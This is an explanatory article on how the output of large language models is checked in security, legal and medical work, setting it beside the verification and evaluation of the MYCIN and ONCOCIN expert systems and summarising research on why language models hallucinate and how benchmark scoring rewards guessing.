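# Checking the output of large language models in high-stakes expert work, and what human oversight requires

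## What it means to check an expert answer

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. Lawyers, doctors and computer security teams now use them to draft legal arguments, diagnoses and verdicts on possible attacks, work that normally takes years of training. A wrong answer can be as well written as a right one, so someone has to compare each individual answer with evidence before anybody acts on it, a step called output verification.

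A monitoring rule alerted a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack, to a login to the mailbox of the user rebecca.blake. The login succeeded and came from an address inside the organisation's network, and the rule rated its severity 3 out of 15. The logs showed seven such logins within three minutes. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave this alert to AIDA, a system of cooperating programs they had built on the language model GPT-4.1. Its final verdict was that the alert was harmless, with a confidence of 0.90. The stated reasons were orderly: one account, one internal address, no failed attempt, and no activity linking the account to an attack. An earlier stage of the same run had reached the opposite verdict with a confidence of 0.95, and its explanation was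 equally well written. According to that explanation, the seven logins were too close together for a person and matched scripted access.

The harmless verdict was correct. Tsegai and colleagues could tell because they were replaying recorded network data that came with annotations of the attacks. An analyst on shift has no such annotations. The analyst can easily run the query again and count the logins, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would explain them. But a thief with the correct password also logs in without a failed attempt. The statement that nothing links the account to an attack is only as reliable as the search behind it, because an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. When the same researchers ran the model in five simpler ways, it wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times, and in 211 of those investigations its searches had returned no records.

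### How the two kinds of system reach an answer

A language model builds its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. In pre-training, developers run a neural network over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections to improve its predictions. Given any text, the finished network computes how probable each possible next piece is, adds one of them, and repeats. In post-training, developers make these continuations more useful by training the network further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that software can confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a database of recent facts. For the mailbox alert, that software was a search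 tool for security logs. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Retrieved documents and tools give the model evidence, but the answer is still a prediction from the text so far, and prediction alone does not check the answer against the world.

The builders of an expert system question human experts and record what they learn as facts and if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the case at hand, and each conclusion can trigger further rules. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) mentions R1/XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, and ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose treatments for chemotherapy patients. A user who doubts a conclusion can trace the rules that led to it. But an expert system is a model of human knowledge as well as a piece of software, so even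 a program without bugs can contain mistaken rules about medicine or tax.

### Checking one answer and testing a whole system

O'Keefe and O'Leary separate two tasks that are often confused. Verification, or "building the system right", means showing that the program matches its specification and that its rules are consistent and complete. Validation, or "building the right system", means showing that its decisions are good enough for the people who will rely on them. Both concern the system as a whole. Validation works much the same way for language models, since anyone can run a model on cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. Verification in this older sense is hard to apply because a language model has no list of rules to search for contradictions. Output verification is a third task, which follows validation and checks individual answers.

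AIDA's results show why validating a system and checking a single answer cannot replace each other. In a test of 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 1,017, of which 99.3 per cent were harmless and the remaining seven belonged to attacks. That is a respectable validation result, but nobody can tell from it which seven alerts to reopen. Checking one closed alert may settle whether that alert was harmless, but it leaves the error rate for the next thousand unknown.

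Validity also depends on how a system is used. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish two risks in validation. Builder's risk is the chance of rejecting a valid system, which wastes development work. User's risk is the chance of accepting an invalid one, which can lead to financial loss or deaths. A high user's risk was tolerable for R1/XCON because the people who had done the job before it had performed rather poorly. They argue that user's risk must be virtually zero for medical systems, but concede that this is very difficult to show. They also warn that a polished interface can give a badly validated system undeserved credibility, a warning that also fits fluent text.

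### Errors, base rates and confidence

A check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the check flags, such as a routine login sent to an analyst as an attack. A false negative is a real problem that the check misses, such as an attack alert closed as harmless. SOC staff also call an alert a "false positive" when there is no attack behind it, and AIDA's final verdict of "false positive" on the mailbox login uses the term in that sense.

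The base rate is the proportion of all cases that contain what the checker is looking for. Attacks caused 225 of the 1,247 test alerts, or 18 per cent. A program that dismissed every alert without reading it would therefore be right 82 per cent of the time but catch no attacks. O'Keefe and O'Leary make the same point with company failures. About 95 to 98 per cent of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a system that predicts bankruptcy could classify 95 per cent of firms correctly without identifying any that failed.

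Tsegai and colleagues report both the false-negative rate, which is the share of attacks that a method misses, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of closed alerts that are harmless. The best-scoring of the five simpler methods missed 91 of the 225 attacks, a false-negative rate of 40.4 per cent, yet its negative predictive value was about 92 per cent. If attacks made up 1 per cent of alerts instead of 18, a method that missed the same share of them could have a negative predictive value above 99 per cent. A manager who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that the method misses few attacks.

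Grounding ties a statement to a source or record that supports it. The statement that there were seven logins was grounded because the log contains them, but the claim that they amounted to an attack was not. The part of AIDA that reviewed this claim flagged it for relying on login frequency and citing no evidence of malicious activity. Retrieving real documents helps with grounding but does not guarantee it. Legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rate at 17 to 33 per cent.

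Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 0.95 confidence, about 95 in 100 are correct. In the mailbox case, the wrong verdict had the higher confidence score. One case can't establish whether a system is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong about one time in twenty at 0.95. For the same reason, a confidence score can't establish whether a particular answer is right, even if the system is well calibrated.

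The last term is the independent check, one whose mistakes do not have the same causes as the mistakes it looks for. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what is at stake. Suppose that one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time. If the better checker errs only where the worse one errs too, the figure is 5 per cent, and the worse checker has added no protection. In general the share of false claims that both accept is

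p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero when they are unrelated. In tests with 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the models' written verdicts. With the error rates above, that correlation gives about 2.1 per cent, four times the figure for unrelated errors.

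When models answered a question about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. Choosing a better second model may not prevent shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among the more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

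Checkers can also rely on the same evidence. AIDA missed one attack in a second set of 337 alerts. Its first stage had searched for a web address that occurred only once in the attacker's sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The three stages that proposed, challenged and decided the verdict all used that single record, and all agreed to close the alert.

### Why these domains are hard to check

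In law, medicine and security, an error can be expensive or impossible to undo. If a security alert is closed by mistake, nobody may look at it again, and the attack behind it continues. In medicine, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the test cases in *First, do NOHARM* from physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Following a model's recommendations directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37 per cent of cases, so the advice was worth having, but even 2.9 per cent may be too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that existing techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

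Few people can judge an expert system's answers. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that the knowledge in such a system is usually scarce, expensive or hard to get at, which is why people build the system. Comparing a page of tax advice with another adviser's plan takes considerable expertise, and even then the difference is hard to measure. Language models produce such pages in large numbers. Wu and colleagues report that 66 per cent of American physicians use these models, and that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. This review takes up some of the expert time that the models save in drafting.

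Experts can also be wrong, or disagree. A co-author of the 1993 survey helped build a system for selecting personnel, and in several test cases the program was right and the earlier human decision was wrong because the expert had missed or misread something. In the NOHARM study, specialists rated individual medical actions for appropriateness. On actions that counted as clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings were within two points of each other 95.5 per cent of the time. That is close agreement, but the specialists used a common scale and judged one action at a time, and it is easier to agree on a single action than on a whole treatment plan.

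### Cheap checks and dear ones

The effort needed to check an answer depends heavily on the claim. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing it. A completed sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, counts programming, mathematics and web search among the tasks that are relatively easy to check, because a user can run the code, give the proof to proof-checking software, or click the link. Expert work includes both claims that are easy to check and claims that are hard to check, often in the same document.

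For example, a reader can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists by looking it up. Lawyers have nevertheless filed invented cases, and Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records such incidents, including *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Courts have begun to require this check. UNC Law Library quotes an amendment to one American state's court rules under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That wording does not cover cases that the brief should have cited but didn't.

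To confirm that no relevant case was left out, somebody has to search again, and the second search may be no better. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, compared the results of identical searches in six legal databases. Only 7 per cent of the cases in the top ten results appeared in all six, and 40 per cent were unique to one database, according to the ABA Journal. Searches can also miss many documents without anyone noticing. In an older study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron found that searches of roughly 350,000 pages retrieved less than 20 per cent of the relevant documents, although the lawyers believed they were finding about three-quarters.

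The difference is partly logical, because a single record can establish that something exists, while a claim that nothing is missing covers every place where something might be. In security, an analyst can confirm the seven mailbox logins by rerunning one query. To confirm that no other activity ties the account to an attack, the analyst has to search other machines, hours and kinds of log, and then judge whether the search was wide enough.

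Medicine has the same division. If a model recommends an antibiotic for five days, a doctor can look up the usual dose and duration in a drug reference. To find out whether the advice leaves out a test, a referral or a warning, the doctor has to think through the case afresh. This second check takes more work, but it also matters most. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of severe errors, so a reviewer who checked only what the answer says would miss most of them.

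Preparation can make answers easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do the same for code. The NOHARM benchmark is an answer key for medical advice. For its 100 basic cases, a panel of 29 physicians helped to assemble ratings of 4,249 possible actions, more than forty per case, with three ratings for each action. With this list, a checker can quickly find what a new model leaves out. But the list covers only those cases and prepared variants of them, so a doctor with a new patient has no such list to check against.

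## Reasoning from written rules, and how expert systems were checked

A doctor who doesn't know the correct answer can still examine the reasoning behind a piece of advice if that reasoning is recorded. Expert systems keep such a record. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for severe infections. They compared its advice with that of specialists and later wrote frankly about its faults, so MYCIN is a good case for judging how much written rules help a person checking the advice.

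In a severe infection, laboratory results are usually incomplete for the first day or two, and the doctor has to begin treatment before they are complete. MYCIN was built to identify the likely organisms from early findings and recommend drugs that would cover them. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 in 1978.

### From a rule to a recommendation

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives several of the rules in English. Rule 037 applies when an organism's identity is still uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (a staining test divides bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative), is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Medical experts supplied both the association and the number.

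MYCIN works backwards from the decision it has to make to the facts it needs, a method called backward chaining. A consultation runs roughly like this:

1. The program starts from one top rule, number 092. If some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that may work and choose the best. So it first has to establish whether any organism needs treatment.
2. An index lists the rules that can settle that point. One of them is rule 090, by which an organism that causes significant disease needs treatment. The program has no organisms on record yet, so it puts a question to the doctor, who enters one.
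3. The program now has to establish whether this organism is significant. Five rules bear on that. By rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
4. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program puts another question to the doctor, who types "blood".
5. Blood is normally sterile, so rule 038 applies and the organism counts as probably significant. Rule 090 then applies too, and the program can return to the top rule.

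The program asks the doctor for a laboratory result first, and uses its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. For a judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. Apart from a few standard opening questions, it therefore asks a question only when a rule needs the answer.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gives each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). Suppose it has assigned an organism certainties of 1.0 for being gram-negative, 0.8 for being rod-shaped and 0.6 for using oxygen. To apply Rule 037, which requires all three, MYCIN takes the lowest value, 0.6, as the certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's own certainty factor, 0.8, so the rule contributes a certainty of 0.48 to its conclusion. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, MYCIN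 does not apply the rule.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. For two supporting rules the program computes

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

If one rule contributes 0.6 and another 0.4, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

The formula is the same as the one for the chance that at least one of two unrelated events happens. It works best when the pieces of evidence are unrelated, but in medicine they often aren't. Fever and a high white cell count, for example, both indicate how severe an infection is. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own book, the team wanted such overlaps because a second line of evidence protects the conclusion when the first is missing or wrong. But when both are present, the program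 can count the shared part of the evidence twice. The team had no general solution, so rule writers had to spot the overlaps and lower the numbers by hand. With enough weak evidence, every conclusion scores about the same, since twenty rules that each contribute 0.2 bring any conclusion to about 0.99.

The same chapter concedes that the team's attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed. The experts' numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. This flaw did less damage in practice than one might expect. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, reports that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed when two researchers varied the precision of the certainty factors over a wide range, so the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers.

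### WHY and HOW

A doctor could respond to any of the program's questions with a command instead of an answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program displays its current goal, to find the organism's category, and the rule it is trying to apply, a variant of rule 037. It lists the conditions it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and the one still open. If the infection did not begin in hospital, the rule will assign the organism to the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8. A second WHY displays the next rule in the chain, which uses the category to identify the organism.

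The HOW command shows where a statement came from. When asked about the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites rule 027 and the certainty factors it produced. When asked about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered. A doctor who distrusts the advice can trace it to a particular rule or an earlier entry, and can go back and change the entry if it was mistaken.

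The program can do this because it records every goal during the consultation, the rules it tried, and why any of them failed. The programmers built the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program can translate any rule it has used into English. To explain why it did not reach a conclusion, it finds the rules that could have led there and shows what blocked them. The explanation and the conclusion come from the same rules, so the explanation faithfully describes what the program did, but it does not show that the rules are medically sound.

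### Checking the rules against each other

Because the rules are written down, a program can also check them for mistakes before the system is used on any patient. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes such a checker for ONCOCIN, Stanford's system for cancer patients on experimental chemotherapy. The checker looks for four kinds of fault. Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation and give different results, and they are redundant if they give the same result. One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions. A rule is missing if a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies it.

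The checker gathers all the rules that set the same value in the same context, finds every condition they use, and lists all combinations of those conditions in a table. The published example checks the rules for the dose of cytoxan in CVP treatment, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules depend on three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight combinations: whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

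| Case | Counts allow full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rule and dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80: 250 mg/m² | none |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67: both give 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | none |
| C4 | no | yes | no | no rule | missing rule |
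| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is smaller | none |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600: as rule 82; 69: the same with a reduction for low counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | none |
| C8 | no | no | no | no rule | missing rule |

Rule 76 is a default. It also fits C1 and C5, but the program uses it only when no ordinary rule applies, so the checker reports no conflict there.

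All four faults lie in the rows where the blood counts are too low for a full dose. A tester whose trial patients all had good counts would have found none of them. The conflict in C6 could also harm patients, because rule 600 makes no dose reduction even when a patient's counts require one.

The checker cannot determine which of the two rules is right. For each missing rule, it writes out the conditions and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in. It compares rules only with one another, so it misses a wrong dose unless another rule contradicts it. If rule 80 gave 2,500 mg/m² instead of 250, the table would still show no fault in C1.

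An expert also has to judge whether a reported fault is real. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, that some combinations, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant, never occur and need no rule. Of the faults involving two rules, only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundancy does no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, which stops at the first rule that succeeds, but it causes problems when someone revises one of the redundant rules and forgets the other.

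In a system with certainty factors, a duplicate rule immediately distorts the result. If a rule and its copy each contribute 0.6, the formula gives 0.84, although there is no new evidence about the patient. Duplicates of weak rules can matter too. Two rules worth 0.1 each give an organism a certainty of 0.19, just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2. If one of them is in the system twice, the certainty rises to 0.27 and the program takes the organism into account.

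Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while they were building ONCOCIN. It found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because someone had filed a rule under the wrong treatment. The specialists found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. Later checkers looked for more kinds of fault. CHECK, described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, also finds circular chains of rules and conditions that nothing in the system can satisfy. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, report that it caught many programming errors before testing began.

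### A blinded test against specialists

Consistent rules can still give bad advice, so the Stanford team also had to test MYCIN on patient cases. In two early studies, each with 15 cases of bacteria in the blood, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of its advice. The team had hoped for 90 per cent, but the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of a colleague's advice.

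*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a study that dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received were added, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

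The evaluators rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, ranging from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student scored 30. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the organism responsible in all ten cases, as did the actual treatment and the prescriptions of three faculty members. The doctors who had treated the patients achieved this coverage partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

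Yu and colleagues attribute the result largely to the program's thoroughness. A doctor has to think of a disease to recognise it, but once a rare disease is in the rules, the program checks for it every time. In one case the clue to tuberculous meningitis was a week of headaches and other symptoms before admission, which is easy to overlook.

The evidence that MYCIN outperformed the faculty is weak. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, and the ratings came from only ten cases. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed in performance, which is unsurprising because one of them was a student. A safer conclusion is that MYCIN's choice of drugs was about as acceptable as a specialist's, at least when someone else had examined the patient and written up the findings.

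The outside specialists also disagreed with each other. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two of them, chosen at random, gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 per cent of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither approval nor rejection reached six votes out of eight. In 15 instances a specialist also rejected a treatment identical to the one he had recommended, and in 22 a specialist rated identical treatments differently. When the team later scored the specialists' own recommendations by the votes of the others, the recommendations averaged about 70 per cent.

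This makes 65 per cent look much better than it does alone, and the remaining 35 per cent should not be read as an error rate. Agreement with specialists is also an imperfect measure of truth. The team counted MYCIN as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both were wrong. They used agreement because a patient may die despite the best treatment or recover despite a poor one. But such a study cannot detect a mistake that the whole profession shares.

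### What a rule leaves out

The case for written rules is that people can read, question and correct them. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that this was only partly true when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include it. A student who types WHY learns which rule the program is using, but not why the rule is correct.

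The missing reasons also matter outside the classroom. An expert who knows the reason for a rule can break it when a case is unusual. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a seven-year-old, most doctors would accept the damage to the teeth, but MYCIN does not contain the information needed to reach that conclusion. Without the reasons, a reviewer also cannot tell from the text of a rule whether new research has made it obsolete.

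Other knowledge is hidden in the way the rules are arranged. In one rule, a condition that the patient is over 17 comes before a condition about alcoholism, so that the program doesn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule explains this, and a later editor might delete the age condition as irrelevant. But the order in which the program tries its rules has no medical meaning, because it follows the rule numbers. A reader can't easily tell which features are deliberate. Clancey reports that people who hadn't written the rules found them hard to modify.

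Some of the missing justification was never available to write down, so it would be unfair to blame only the programmers. Clancey notes that physicians often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or answered slowly and tentatively.

### The cost of building and testing a rule base

Turning experts' knowledge into rules was slow, and *Major Lessons from This Work* describes it as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. The specialist usually does not understand computers, and the engineer who writes the rules does not know the specialty, so misunderstandings can go unnoticed until the program makes a mistake. The Stanford team tried to let experts enter their knowledge directly, mostly without success. The team also had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Their best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping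 the rules coherent.

Adding a rule to an expert system can spoil its advice on cases it used to handle well, because the new rule can interact with old ones. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after every change.

The meningitis rules had been tested on several hundred cases, but Suwa and colleagues concede that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a fully debugged rule base. There are too many possible combinations of conditions to test them all. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, which fit in a table, but twenty make more than a million. A typical MYCIN consultation involved 50 or 60 questions, many of them with more than two possible answers. The rule checker keeps the number of combinations manageable by taking one small group of rules at a time, but it cannot show whether the advice from a long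 chain of rules is sound.

### Cases outside the rules

Expert systems are also brittle, meaning that their performance can collapse abruptly when a case falls outside their rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy showed this by entering into MYCIN that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but it accepted the entry without detecting a contradiction that a medical student would have noticed at once.

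McCarthy was trying to make the program fail, but an ordinary patient can also fall outside the rules. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, so it could not identify an infection by any other organism. Its builders also assumed that it would analyse the patient's condition at a single point in time, so the design was poorly suited to monitoring over several days. The WHY and HOW commands offer limited protection because they show only the rules that the program used or rejected. A doctor has to know the subject to notice that no rule deals with the patient's real problem.

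### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978. Inconvenience, expense and weak demand were greater obstacles than the quality of the advice. As *Major Lessons from This Work* recounts, doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions, some of them about results already stored on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Most would rather have telephoned a specialist. The program also ran only on expensive research computers, which was hard to justify for advice on meningitis and blood infections alone. Doctors at a teaching hospital such as Stanford's needed the help less than others did, or at least did not want it.

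The team had assumed that a proven need and a program that performed well would be enough, and later called this naive. For ONCOCIN, they chose a setting where doctors already recorded each visit on a standard form, and let the doctors enter the data with a special keypad. They also tried a version in which the doctor proposed a treatment first and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

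## Why a fluent answer can be wrong

When MYCIN gave bad advice, its builders could look for a wrong or missing rule. A language model has no such list of rules, but statistics can explain some of its errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fresh from pre-training must get a certain share of some kinds of fact wrong. It also argues that the usual tests of models reward guessing. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Nature* published a version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

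The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each reply was a proper date in the right format, so a reader who saw only one would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

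### Writing a true statement and recognising one

A program that writes only true statements must in effect be able to reject false ones. If its training gives it no way to tell true from false on some subject, it will write falsehoods about that subject. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a sorting test.

Take all the plausible statements of one kind, for example every sentence that gives a named person a birthday. Some are valid and the rest are errors. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own writing then obeys the bound

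error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the probability threshold and the share of the training text above it.

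To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the valid items, so that it mislabels 10 per cent of the test items. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors make up more than 10 per cent of what the model writes. The valid items it rejects make up 10 per cent of the training text and lie below the threshold. If δ is zero, 10 per cent of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. In total, about 20 per cent of the model's output is false, which is twice the share of test items it mislabelled.

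Under this bound, a model can be excellent at some things and poor at others. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can easily tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells a word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict them, because nothing in a picture indicates the date. A model can learn grammar, tone and legal phrasing from patterns too, but many of the details in an expert answer are more like the birthdays.

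### Facts that occur only once

Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a thousand of them does not help anyone work out the next. For such facts, the researchers can estimate a minimum error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should give false dates at least about 20 per cent of the time.

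The link between single occurrences and errors comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. When 20 per cent of the records in a large sample are of people who appear only once, about 20 per cent of further records are likely to be of people who have not appeared before. The model has no date for these people. But the training text usually gives a date when it mentions someone, and a calibrated model gives dates about as often as the text does, so it guesses, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

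The full result for arbitrary facts is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs once and N is the number of examples. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question, 364 for a birthday. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, a billion examples put the minimum error rate at about 19 per cent. With only a million examples the minimum falls below 8 per cent, so the result is informative only for very large training sets, which language models do have. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so for facts of this kind the bound could hardly be much higher.

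Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in their training text. They should likewise be more accurate about a landmark ruling than about the docket number of an obscure one. A lawyer who tests a model on famous cases will probably overestimate its accuracy.

### Which models the bounds cover

The proofs assume that the training text contains no false statements. This assumption favors the models, because real training text contains many errors that they can repeat. The proofs also treat each output as wholly valid or wholly wrong, so a long memo with one invented citation counts the same as an entirely invented one. The result for facts seen once further assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, but in much expert knowledge they are related. The right dose of a drug, for instance, is related to the doses of similar drugs, so a model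 may be able to infer part of it.

The bounds depend on a model's calibration, but not on how it is built or on its writing one word at a time. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because if the model's output lay above the threshold more often than the training text does, further training would improve the fit by scaling down those probabilities. Post-training has other goals and can make δ larger. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred outputs. When δ is large, the formula no longer implies that a model must make errors.

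Hallucination is not inevitable in the models people use. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that could never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Like an expert system, it would cover only a narrow range of questions. Language models appeal commercially because they attempt almost any question, so their developers must teach them when not to answer.

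### Why models guess

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even a wild guess at a birthday earns slightly more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

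They propose to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The 60 per cent guess now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is the better choice.

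| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm varies with the problem and the user. A hospital or a law firm testing a model for one purpose is better placed to set its own threshold.

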